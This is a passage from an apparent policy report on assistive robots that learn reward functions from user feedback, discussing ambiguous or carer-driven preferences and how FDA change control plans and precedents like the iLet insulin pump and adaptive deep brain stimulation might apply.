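Jonnavittula and Losey's remedy depends on generating alternative demonstrations that the user could also have given. For each demonstration, the software produces versions with small random slips, with fewer joystick commands, and with the joystick held more steadily. In the study with 10 students, this full set worked better than random slips alone, and participants rated the resulting robot more highly.

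Evidence from human participants suggests that the method corrects for limits on what people can demonstrate, but only for limits that the experiment imposed. The method also needs tuning, and it cannot remove the ambiguity. A user who tilts the cup on purpose, perhaps to reach a straw, might give the same demonstration as one who cannot avoid tilting it. A robot that keeps both explanations open at least has a reason to ask the user.

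### A carer's wishes in place of the user's

The person who corrects an assistive robot may not be the person it assists. A carer with several people to feed might teach a feeding arm to move quickly when its user would rather eat slowly. The food arrives either way, so a test of task success would not reveal whose preference the robot had learned.

Studies with people have found such disagreements. In *Misalignments of values and preferences*, some professional carers wanted technology that would alert them to falls and other dangers, while some participants found alerts burdensome and unnecessary. The carers in *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) all wanted some supervision over a robot in assisted living, but also thought residents should be able to make requests. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, consulted 23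 people, including only five residents, about a robot that would accompany care home residents to therapy, and found tensions between values such as autonomy and safety. Because people can want different things from the same robot, it could learn the wrong person's objective, though none of these studies shows that happening.

The usual learning method can easily make this mistake because it has no variable for who gave each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and explains that a standard learner merges everyone's answers into a single ranking. Suppose the user always chooses approach A and the carer always chooses approach B. If both answer equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores, as if one person had no preference. If the carer answers three times as often as the user, B scores about 1.1 points higher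 than A (the natural logarithm of 3), as if one slightly inconsistent person preferred B.

Labelling each correction with the user's name would help but may not be enough to undo one person's influence. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated robots that took corrections from three scripted users in turn, then tried to remove one user's influence. The robots learned directly which actions to take, without a reward function. When users corrected a robot by taking full control, retraining it on the other users' sessions in their original order removed the influence as well as random variation in training allowed.

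When users only nudged the robot, none of the methods tested fully worked. If a nudge moves the robot 30% of the way towards what the user wants, the recorded correction is still 70% the robot's own action, which the removed user may have shaped. Similarly, a carer's habits could remain in the corrections made by the person being cared for.

Other proposals make the conflict explicit. In one option from *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), the robot consults the carer whenever a resident asks for something outside the prescribed care, which settles most disputes in the carer's favour. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) instead has the robot weigh both people's arguments, for example over whether to repeat a frailty test. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and opposing arguments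 lower. An argument that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.75 if the combined strength of the supporting arguments exceeds that of the opposing arguments by 1. Anyone can trace how the robot reached its decision, but the outcome depends on base scores that someone has to choose. The paper demonstrates the method on a worked case, not in a trial.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes grouping users with similar preferences and learning one reward function for each group, partly because many individual robot behaviours are hard to validate before deployment. A certifier might well prefer to test five objectives rather than five thousand. But grouping would not determine whether the robot in a particular home should follow the user or the carer.

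### Comfort now and health later

Someone recovering from a stroke may prefer an exoskeleton to do most of the work, while a therapist wants the patient's own muscles to do more of it. Asking the patient which setting feels better cannot reveal this conflict. In the study by Ramella and colleagues, for example, people judged each pattern of assistance after 20 seconds of walking. Changes in muscle strength take weeks, so they affect neither the answers nor the features in the reward function. An exoskeleton using the learned weights could match the patient's preferences perfectly and still slow recovery.

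A walking test with patients wearing the device would not reveal the problem, and extra help might even improve the result. To detect it, a tester would have to follow patients for weeks, measure how well they walk without the device, and compare them with patients who received less help. The exoskeleton studies from 2020 onwards described above could not do this, because their participants had nothing to recover from. The risk for these systems is therefore inferred from how the learning works, and no experiment described here has measured it.

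People may also disagree about whether the objective is wrong. An adult who understands the consequences may reasonably choose comfort. According to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), participants in one study welcomed mild pressure from a robot to do therapeutic exercises. In another, some wanted a robot to make people do things for their own good, such as taking medication. In a third, people felt that a robot should never have the authority to judge patients.

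Developers can give the professional more control, for example by having the robot learn from therapists' ratings, as in the Lokomat study. The therapist could also set a range of assistance and let the patient's preferences determine the level within it, much as Liu and colleagues set a safe range in advance. An engineer could also add the wearer's own effort as a feature, but someone would then have to decide how much it counts, which would raise the conflict between user and professional again.

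### Preferences that the robot changes

A robot that keeps learning may also influence the preferences it is trying to learn. Zhong and Schmiedel give the example of care home residents who let a robot turn on the light for them. They warn that relying on a robot for such simple tasks, though convenient, could reduce mental stimulation and gradually erode autonomy. If that made residents want still more help, the robot would learn from their feedback to provide it. Zhong and Schmiedel did not test this.

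If the robot has changed the user's preferences, the learned objective would match the current ones, so the robot would pass a test of task success and probably a satisfaction survey too. To identify the robot as the cause, a researcher would need to know what the user would have wanted without it. Pathak and Krishna could make this kind of comparison only because their users were scripts, so they could rerun the whole history without one user. They found that a robot's past learning can shape later feedback. For example, if one user teaches the robot to go through the lower of two gaps in a wall, the next user corrects a robot that is already heading there. But the scripted users' preferences never changed, so the finding doesn't show whether a robot can change what its users want.

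Preferences also change for reasons other than the robot's influence. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) found that older adults' desire to control an AI agent shifted as their health declined. A robot should probably adapt to a change like that, but the user's corrections might look the same whether illness or the robot had caused it.

One of Pathak and Krishna's control experiments suggests a partial remedy. Users corrected the original robot instead of the current one, so their corrections did not depend on what the robot had learned since. A manufacturer could similarly ask the user to compare the same recorded movements every few months, so that the answers would not depend on which options the current robot offered. Changes in the answers could show that a preference had shifted, but not why.

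## How does the FDA authorise changes before they are made?

A manufacturer that discovers one of these faults after sale will usually want to change the software, and it may need the FDA's permission first. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the ordinary rules. For a device cleared through 510(k), the manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change to its design or energy source. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval: with some exceptions, any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the original application. For lesser changes, the manufacturer mainly has to keep its own records.

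This rule suits a locked device, whose software gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. Each release can be assessed separately. But a company that wants to retrain its software every few months would have to keep submitting new applications. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a set of future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

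### From discussion paper to law

The FDA proposed these plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper about medical software that uses machine learning. Congress wrote them into law on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all medical devices, with or without AI.

Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the FDA may approve a plan for a device with premarket approval if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". Read literally, this condition applies to the original device and not to the versions that follow. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA's guidance more clearly requires reviewers to reach a favourable decision on the device including each planned change before authorising a plan.

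Under section 515C, a competitor can use a device with a plan as a predicate in a 510(k) application, but only in the version that the FDA reviewed before any changes were made under the plan. According to the guidance, a changed version becomes eligible once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in April 2023, finalised it on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025. The December text was already final, although *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) describes it as initial guidance. The reissue seems to have changed little. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has the same three-part structure as the 2024 version and covers the same routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the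 lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lists the same limits and six examples as the 2024 version and puts the flowchart on the same page.

*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes more visible changes between the draft and the December text. The FDA widened the scope from machine learning to all AI and gave manufacturers some room to repeat a failed test. It also replaced a recommendation for "real-world monitoring" with one for post-market surveillance plans and procedures, which Baumhardt reads as a more formal approach.

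The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that wants one must submit it with an application for premarket approval, a De Novo request or a 510(k), even if the device is already on sale. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device.

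### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care. It monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. In this example, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and the software's sensitivity, the proportion of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test.

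The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers where new data will come from, whether they represent the intended patients, and how the manufacturer will establish the right answer for each case. Developers must not have access to the data reserved for testing.
- **Re-training** covers which parts of the software may change and what will trigger a change, such as a certain quantity of new data. The FDA's list of parts that might change includes the loss function, a formula that scores a model's errors during training and the closest thing on the list to a reward function.
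- **Performance evaluation** covers the tests and the pass marks, which the manufacturer sets in advance. If the software drives hardware, the tests must include the effect on the hardware.
- **Update procedures** cover how the manufacturer will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

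The performance tests compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original matters if a plan allows many updates. If the margin for sensitivity were 2 percentage points and the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without failing a test.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment.

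The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another, their combined effect, and their effect on the rest of the device. For example, a change to an arm's motion software might be safe alone but cause harm once a second change makes the gripper close faster.

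### Staying within the intended use

A plan cannot change what a device is for. The FDA also expects most plans to stay within the device's indications for use, which describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is meant for. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too difficult to assess in advance, although it might accept a minor one, such as adding a compatible accessory.

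Within these limits, the FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable: improvements in measured performance, new inputs or compatible equipment, and some changes in use, such as tailoring the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. Its six hypothetical examples show which changes it would consider suitable and which it would not.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
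|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Running on phones and tablets with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Better recommendations for patients with a particular condition, at specific sites | The same change, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
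| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy kept above a set level | Using data from a new patient population, or changing the drug's dosing |

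In the intensive care example, the manufacturer added a new ability unintentionally. It retrained the software to improve its sensitivity, then noticed that the software could also predict instability. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer would need a new application before it could claim this improvement. The ultrasound example is stricter. Children were already among the device's intended patients, and the only problem was that the plan had not mentioned an improvement for that subgroup.

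FDA staff described two further limits in a January 2025 webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). One participant asked whether a plan could add AI retraining to an approved device whose algorithms do not use AI. A panellist replied that this could be "a little bit problematic", because the studies behind the original software might be very different from those that AI would need. Another panellist thought that a change would probably be too significant for a plan if it required a clinical study risky enough to need the FDA's prior approval. Both answers were informal and depended on the device, but they are discouraging for a company hoping to add learning to an existing exoskeleton through a plan alone.

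### Automatic updates and local adaptations

The guidance covers devices that update themselves, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The manufacturer must state whether each change will be automatic, involve a person, or both, and how often changes will happen. The frequency can range from once a year or less, for a mostly locked device, to continuously as the device receives new data.

The plan must also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local adaptations, which differ between devices, for example to suit a particular hospital or patient. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a local adaptation, and the labelling should reflect any site-specific changes.

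Automatic changes add complexity, and the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit them with "boundaries or guardrails", but it gives no example of a suitable boundary. It advises manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with its staff before applying for authorisation, and staff at the webinar gave the same advice about local updates.

In all six examples, the manufacturer makes the change and tests it before release, and none involves an automatic update. The ventilator software comes closest to adapting locally to one patient, but the manufacturer retrains it for a group of patients and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. A healthcare provider then enters the recommended settings into the ventilator.

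The protocol depends on having time to test a change before it is used, but a device that learns continuously may leave none. A manufacturer could perhaps have the software run a fixed set of tests before each update takes effect, or test the whole permitted range of changes in advance. The FDA has not said in the guidance whether either would be enough.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, presents plans as an efficient route for surgical products that learn continuously. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning". These views are compatible, because the FDA is willing to consider such plans but has not promised to authorise them.

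### Labels and departures from the plan

The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and warn them that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the manufacturer should describe what it changed, the data behind the change and how well the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes as if they were already available, because false labelling can make the device legally "misbranded".

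A manufacturer may skip a planned change or file an ordinary application for it instead. But making the change differently from the plan is a deviation. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer cannot use the reference standard it specified, so it substitutes another. The change is on the list, but the manufacturer needs a new application because it has not followed the protocol.

According to the FDA, a deviation from the plan would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and selling such a device is illegal. The FDA can seek to have the products seized or ask a court to stop their sale. A manufacturer that wants to change the plan, for example by rewriting one of its tests, generally has to submit another application.

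### Fibresolve, a plan in practice

Fibresolve, from the California company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and telling them apart sometimes requires a risky surgical biopsy. The first version analysed only a chest CT scan. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo route, with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the company made under the plan. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

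The update added a second neural network that analyses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Fibresolve combines the results of the two networks. If the breathing measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 test patients, the software uses the original network alone. The FDA considers adding this kind of input potentially suitable for a plan.

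The company trained the new network on patients from the same group it had used for version 1, and none of them were among the test patients. The plan set two requirements in advance. Version 2 had to meet the original device's targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the statistical analysis had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more on either measure.

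The company ran both versions on the same scans from 300 patients, which had also been used to test version 1. Surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis for 284 of the patients. The company separately looked at 137 patients with the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is intended for.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
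| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed about only 10 of the 300 patients, and judging by the figures, version 2 was right about eight of them. That is too few to show that version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not claim a statistically clear improvement. Among patients whose breathing was still fairly normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. But the plan did not require an improvement, and its 10-point margin meant that even a slightly worse version could have passed.

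Testing both versions on the same patients means that any difference in the results must come from the software. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, and that knowledge can influence the design of the next version. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. The cases also may not represent current patients and scanners well, because they came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018.

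Even so, this is roughly how a plan is supposed to work. The company made one listed change, tested it against criteria it had set beforehand, and avoided a new application. It could do this because the goal stayed fixed: both versions were meant to diagnose the same disease, and the company had an independent way of finding out which patients had it. Fibresolve also remained locked, since version 2 does not learn from the patients it is used on.

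### How many devices have a plan?

Few manufacturers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

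Dabek and colleagues also checked whether four elements of each plan were reported publicly: a list of changes (reported for 90% of plans), a modification protocol (83%), arrangements for notifying users (74%) and an impact assessment (72%). All four were reported for 72% of the plans. A plan may contain elements that were not reported, because the FDA sees documents that the public does not, but a user or carer would have no easy way to find out.

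Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not yet been identified. The effort of filing an application cannot fully explain the low uptake, since the manufacturers of all 794 devices were seeking authorisation anyway. The guidance was still a draft for most of the period, which may partly explain it. Some companies may also have been unable to specify their future changes in enough detail, or may have expected to make none that needed review.

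For assistive robots, it matters more whether any plan covers a robot or allows automatic or patient-specific updates. The total doesn't show this, because Eglovitch does not break down the 43 plans by type of device or by how their updates work. Fibresolve, at least, is neither a robot nor a device that adapts to its user. MedTech Dive reported that in November 2024 the FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, though it may have authorised one since.

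## How have regulators treated devices that already adapt to one patient?

When Paulsen said that the FDA had authorised no adaptive AI-enabled device, the agency had already cleared the iLet, an insulin system that keeps learning how much insulin its user needs. Presumably the FDA does not count the iLet's control algorithm as AI. The iLet changes its own dosing in the user's home without anyone checking each change first. In February 2025 the FDA also approved a brain stimulator that adjusts itself to the patient's brain activity. A fault in either device could do serious harm, so the evidence and limits that satisfied the FDA give robot manufacturers a useful guide to what it might accept, whether or not it counts these devices as AI.

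### The iLet learns doses, not targets

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, and too much can lower it until they become confused or lose consciousness. Conventional insulin pumps need someone to enter several settings first, such as the background rate of insulin and the amount to give per gram of carbohydrate. The iLet, a pump made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's weight to start.

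The FDA's clearance documents (2023) describe three algorithms that run in parallel. One adjusts the background insulin, one adds corrections, and one covers meals. The software reads a glucose sensor and works out a dose every five minutes. At mealtimes, the user names the meal and says whether it contains more carbohydrate than usual, less, or the usual amount. According to the FDA press release, the algorithm "learns over time" how much insulin that person needs. Beta Bionics calls this "lifelong adaptive learning".

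The iLet's user can choose among three glucose targets (110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre) and can set a different one for part of the day. The device cannot learn any other target, and the user cannot change a dose. Fixed caps limit an automatic sensor-based correction to 3 units of insulin, a meal dose to 24 units, and background insulin to 11.5 units an hour, whatever the software has learned.

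In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022) randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres to either the iLet bionic pancreas (219 people) or their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor (107 people). After 13 weeks, average glycated haemoglobin, which reflects glucose levels over the previous two or three months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the other group.

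The two groups spent about the same small proportion of time at very low glucose levels. Severe hypoglycaemia, in which low glucose impairs someone so much that they need help, occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. These rates come from only 10 and 3 episodes, so the difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. The caps could also keep the iLet from giving enough insulin. Two children had long periods of high glucose while it was giving as much as its algorithms allowed, and doctors prescribed them an extra insulin.

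The benefit appeared within four weeks and then held steady, which is some evidence that the learning did not drift. But the test lasted only 13 weeks, and the software may go on learning for life. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a later meta-analysis, combined four studies, none of which followed people for longer than 13 weeks.

### Learning as part of the cleared device

Beta Bionics used the 510(k) route, with Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ controller as the predicate. Control-IQ targets a fixed 110 milligrams per decilitre and relies on manually entered dosing settings. The FDA accepted a controller that learns its user's needs as substantially equivalent to one that starts from those settings.

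Both products belong to a Class II category that the FDA created for Control-IQ. The category's special controls appear in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022). The manufacturer must supply clinical data from representative users and collect more after sale if the FDA considers it necessary. It must also train users and show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with a sensor or pump.

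None of the special controls mentions learning. For example, the controller must store its commands, alarms, malfunctions and connection problems, but it need not store the learned values behind each command. An investigator could therefore find out what dose the device ordered without being able to tell why.

The clearance documents do not mention a predetermined change control plan either. The FDA apparently treated the learning as part of how the cleared device works, so adjusting the dose for a particular user did not count as changing the device. Changes by the manufacturer are treated differently. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that Insulet, which makes a competing controller, filed a new 510(k) just to update the performance specifications for compatible glucose sensors.

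The iLet family now includes a product with a change control plan. Innolitics' *iLet ACE Pump*, a copy of an FDA record, lists one for the pump the agency cleared in April 2026. The pump delivers the insulin, but the learning takes place in the dosing software, which the FDA regulates as a separate device.

### A stimulator that reacts within a clinician's limits

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from wires implanted in the brain. In the standard version, a clinician programs the pulses at a fixed strength. Medtronic (2025) announced the approval of an adaptive version, which automatically adjusts the strength in response to electrical rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second near the wires.

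FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes two modes of adaptive stimulation. In single-threshold mode, stimulation increases when the signal is above a threshold and decreases when it is below. Dual-threshold mode acts more slowly and adjusts stimulation to keep the signal between two thresholds. The clinician sets these thresholds for each patient, along with the minimum and maximum strength of stimulation. In the main trial, the minimum and maximum differed by less than 1 milliamp on average. The patient can pause the adaptive mode at any time, which returns stimulation to a fixed strength the clinician has programmed.

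On this description, the stimulator adapts but does not learn. Given the same settings and brain signals, it should respond the same way after a year as on the first day. It works more like a thermostat than like the iLet, and arguably still counts as a locked device.

Medtronic had to run a clinical trial to switch on its adaptive software in the United States, even though the software was already in stimulators implanted in patients. The company filed a supplement to its premarket approval, supported by the trial, which was called ADAPT-PD. It had sold the feature in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025.

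The trial enrolled 85 people who already had a stimulator, at 10 centres in North America and Europe. They began with about a month of their usual continuous stimulation. Clinicians then spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive modes. Patients who found a mode acceptable used it for a month, and those who accepted both tried them in random order. The main measure came from a diary in which patients recorded every half hour whether their symptoms were under control and whether involuntary movements were troubling them.

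The planned measure of success proved statistically inadequate during the FDA's review. The revised analysis counted a patient as a success if the adaptive mode reduced their good time (time with controlled symptoms and no troublesome involuntary movements) by no more than two hours a day. About 79% of patients met this standard in single-threshold mode and 91% in dual-threshold mode. Dual-threshold mode also added an average of 1.3 hours of good time a day, whereas single-threshold mode made no clinically significant difference.

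These figures probably make the device look better than it is. Patients knew when they were receiving adaptive stimulation, and those who found a mode unacceptable left that part of the trial before the main measurement. The FDA concluded that the trial could not show whether adaptive stimulation worked better than continuous stimulation. It approved the feature as an option for "carefully selected patients".

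Stimulation caused problems, such as worse Parkinson's symptoms, for 56% of patients during the adjustment phase and for 28% during the month or two of evaluation. Most problems went away after clinicians reprogrammed the stimulator, switched modes or paused the adaptation. The FDA's measures for managing these risks include regular follow-up and prompt access to unscheduled appointments. For a related supplement, the FDA required the labelling to specify what training or experience practitioners need.

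The labelling also tells clinicians not to use the adaptive mode in patients with two implanted stimulators, because one device could detect the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, a small study of the commercial system, similarly found that interference in the signal made the stimulation adapt wrongly, though six of its eight patients still chose to keep the adaptive mode. A simple control rule can therefore follow the wrong signal, much as a learned reward function can reward the wrong feature.

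### Who sets the target?

The iLet gets better at reaching a glucose level that the user has selected from an approved list. That target is a setting, as are the stimulator's thresholds, so neither device learns its objective. Other insulin controllers also don't let the algorithm choose the target. Insulet's Omnipod 5, for example, lets the user switch to a temporary target of 150 milligrams per decilitre for exercise, according to Innolitics.

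| | iLet | Adaptive brain stimulation | Feeding arm with a learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes during use | Insulin doses and the learned values behind them | Strength of stimulation | The reward weights, and therefore the arm's choice of movement |
| What stays fixed | The learning algorithms and the list of targets | The control rule, and the thresholds until a clinician changes them | The features and the update rule |
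| Who sets the target | The user, from three options | The clinician | The update rule, using the user's feedback |
| What limits the adaptation | Caps on doses | Minimum and maximum strength, set for each patient | Any limits that the manufacturer adds |
| How someone can check the result | Glucose sensor and blood test | Brain signal and symptom diary | The user's opinion, with no agreed physiological measure |

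The last row is the hardest to change. A glucose sensor can show that the iLet is giving the wrong doses even if its user never complains. The same measurement can be used across thousands of people. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reported that 3,061 users spent a median of 67.3% of their time in the recommended glucose range over a year.

An engineer can measure how fast a spoon moves, how close it comes to the cheek, or how much force an exoskeleton applies, but no instrument can show whether a particular diner finds that speed comfortable or whether the wearer wanted that much help.

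### The case for following these precedents

A robot manufacturer could argue that the FDA has already accepted the most difficult principle, that a device can keep learning from its user after it is cleared. Every iLet ends up dosing differently, may keep changing for years, and controls a drug that is dangerous in the wrong amount. The FDA cleared its learning algorithms once, based on a trial, and did not require a new application whenever a device learned something. By the same reasoning, a robot's update rule could be part of the cleared design. If a trial showed that the rule produced safe and satisfactory behaviour with representative users, the weights it learned from one user would count as the product working as intended.

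The ADAPT-PD trial also weakens the objection that comfort is subjective. Its main results came from patients' diaries, and the scores from a wrist-worn sensor did not correlate with the standard measures. The FDA also considered patients' preferences. Of the 40 people who answered after using dual-threshold mode, 28 preferred it and 4 preferred their previous stimulation. When the long-term phase began, 44 of 45 patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

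The maker of a feeding arm could run a comparable trial. Participants could eat with the factory weights for one month and the learned weights for another, keep a diary of their meals, and say which set they preferred. The arm could also have a button that restored the factory weights, as pausing the adaptive mode restores fixed stimulation. On this view, a robot maker would need a good trial and sensible limits, but not a physiological measure of comfort.

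### The case against

The diaries in ADAPT-PD were useful partly because the stimulator did not learn from them. It followed a brain signal, using thresholds that a clinician chose, so the patient's experience was a separate check. A robot with a learned objective uses the patient's experience to decide what to aim for. If weak arms distort the user's feedback, or a hurried carer gives it instead, later feedback may repeat the error and seem to confirm that the robot is right. A separate diary would help, but the same person might have to fill it in, perhaps with the same carer assisting.

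Subjective measures can also conflict. Most ADAPT-PD patients preferred adaptive stimulation, yet their average quality-of-life scores hardly changed. Parkinson's researchers at least have a standard diary, but DESĪN had to devise its own scale for Obi3.

Averages are also a problem for robots that learn their objectives. Participants in the iLet trial needed different doses, but their glucose targets were all within 20 milligrams per decilitre of one another, and a sensor could measure whether each person had reached theirs. A learned objective differs between users, so a high average satisfaction score could hide a few people whose robots had learned the opposite of what they wanted.

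The limits do not transfer easily to robots either. A cap of 3 units restricts the iLet's dose directly, whatever the device has learned. But even if a robot's reward weights are capped, a modest change in them can make it choose a very different movement, as a single answer did in the feeding example.

Finally, both precedents depend on medical supervision. The iLet requires a prescription, and ADAPT-PD patients could return to a clinic when the stimulation made them worse. A Class I feeding arm may have no specialist supervising its first months of learning, and it normally goes through no premarket review in which the FDA could ask for one.

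The precedents are much more useful for a robot that learns how to reach a target someone else has set than for one that learns what its user wants. For instance, a therapist could give an exoskeleton a target walking speed and a permitted range of assistance, and the device could learn the timing that best achieved that speed. Anyone with a stopwatch could check the speed, and the FDA's special controls for exoskeletons already require clinical testing and training. If the exoskeleton instead used its wearer's comparisons to learn how much help to give, it would be choosing the kind of target that the iLet's user and the stimulator's clinician set in advance.

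## Could a change control plan cover a learned reward function?

A predetermined change control plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application to the FDA. A manufacturer of a robot that learns from its user therefore has to decide whether new reward weights count as a change to the device before drafting a plan. The FDA cleared the iLet without mentioning a plan for the doses its software learns, and a robot maker might hope for the same treatment.

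### Settings and modifications

A learned weight resembles both a setting and a modification to the device. An installer who lowers Jaco's speed limit changes a setting, while a manufacturer that releases new motion software modifies the device and must work out whether it needs the FDA's permission. A learned weight may lie within a range the manufacturer chose, as a setting does, but nobody selected its value, and it can lead to movements that nobody has tested.

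Learning could be read as the normal operation of an authorised feature, and the wording of the FDA's guidance gives this reading some support. The guidance is addressed to software that "the manufacturer intends to modify over time", and it defines training data as data that the manufacturer uses to build a model. A diner who tells the robot which approach they prefer is not the manufacturer, and the company may never see the answer.

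On the opposite reading, every new set of weights modifies the device. The guidance's passages on automatic and patient-specific changes would have little purpose if learning after sale always counted as normal operation. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) also argue that a device that changes without its manufacturer's supervision no longer matches the version regulators approved.

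Under the 510(k) rules, the significance of a change depends on how much it could affect safety or effectiveness. The size of a change in a reward weight is a poor measure of that effect. For example, with a clearance weight of 1, raising the speed weight from 1.19 to 1.21 switches the arm from approach B to approach A and lowers its clearance score from 0.9 to 0.3.

If learning counts as normal operation, the FDA reviews the update rule once and the company needs no change control plan for the weights. But the original application then has to show that the rule is safe for all the intended users. A company that decides on its own that learning is normal operation also risks the FDA disagreeing. Manufacturers often record a change internally, in a "letter to file", when they judge that it needs no application. Innolitics reports that the FDA publicly rejected one such decision by the device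 maker Nihon Kohden.

If each new set of weights is a modification, 500 arms that each receive three answers a day would produce 1,500 local modifications daily. The company is supposed to update the labelling to reflect them, and a device that must carry a unique identifier needs a new one for each new version. To avoid this, the company would have to persuade the FDA that the update rule and the permitted range define the version, whatever the current weights are. The company could also be liable if an arm learned weights outside the plan, even if it didn't know about the deviation.

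An update to the weights resembles a setting if the manufacturer has already tested the behaviour it produces and the FDA has reviewed that evidence. An update that can produce behaviour outside the evidence resembles a modification, even though the user caused it. This would be a sensible dividing line, but the FDA has not adopted it, and other regulators might draw the line elsewhere. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, notes that countries differ on which software changes need a new application, and therefore on what belongs in a plan.

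### A draft plan for the feeding arm

An exempt arm has no application in which the company could submit a plan. If the FDA decided that reward learning ends the exemption, the company could include a plan in a De Novo request. When the FDA authorises an AI device with a plan by this route, it expects to write special controls for the new type of device, which may include requirements for the plan. The first company to apply might therefore shape the rules for its competitors.

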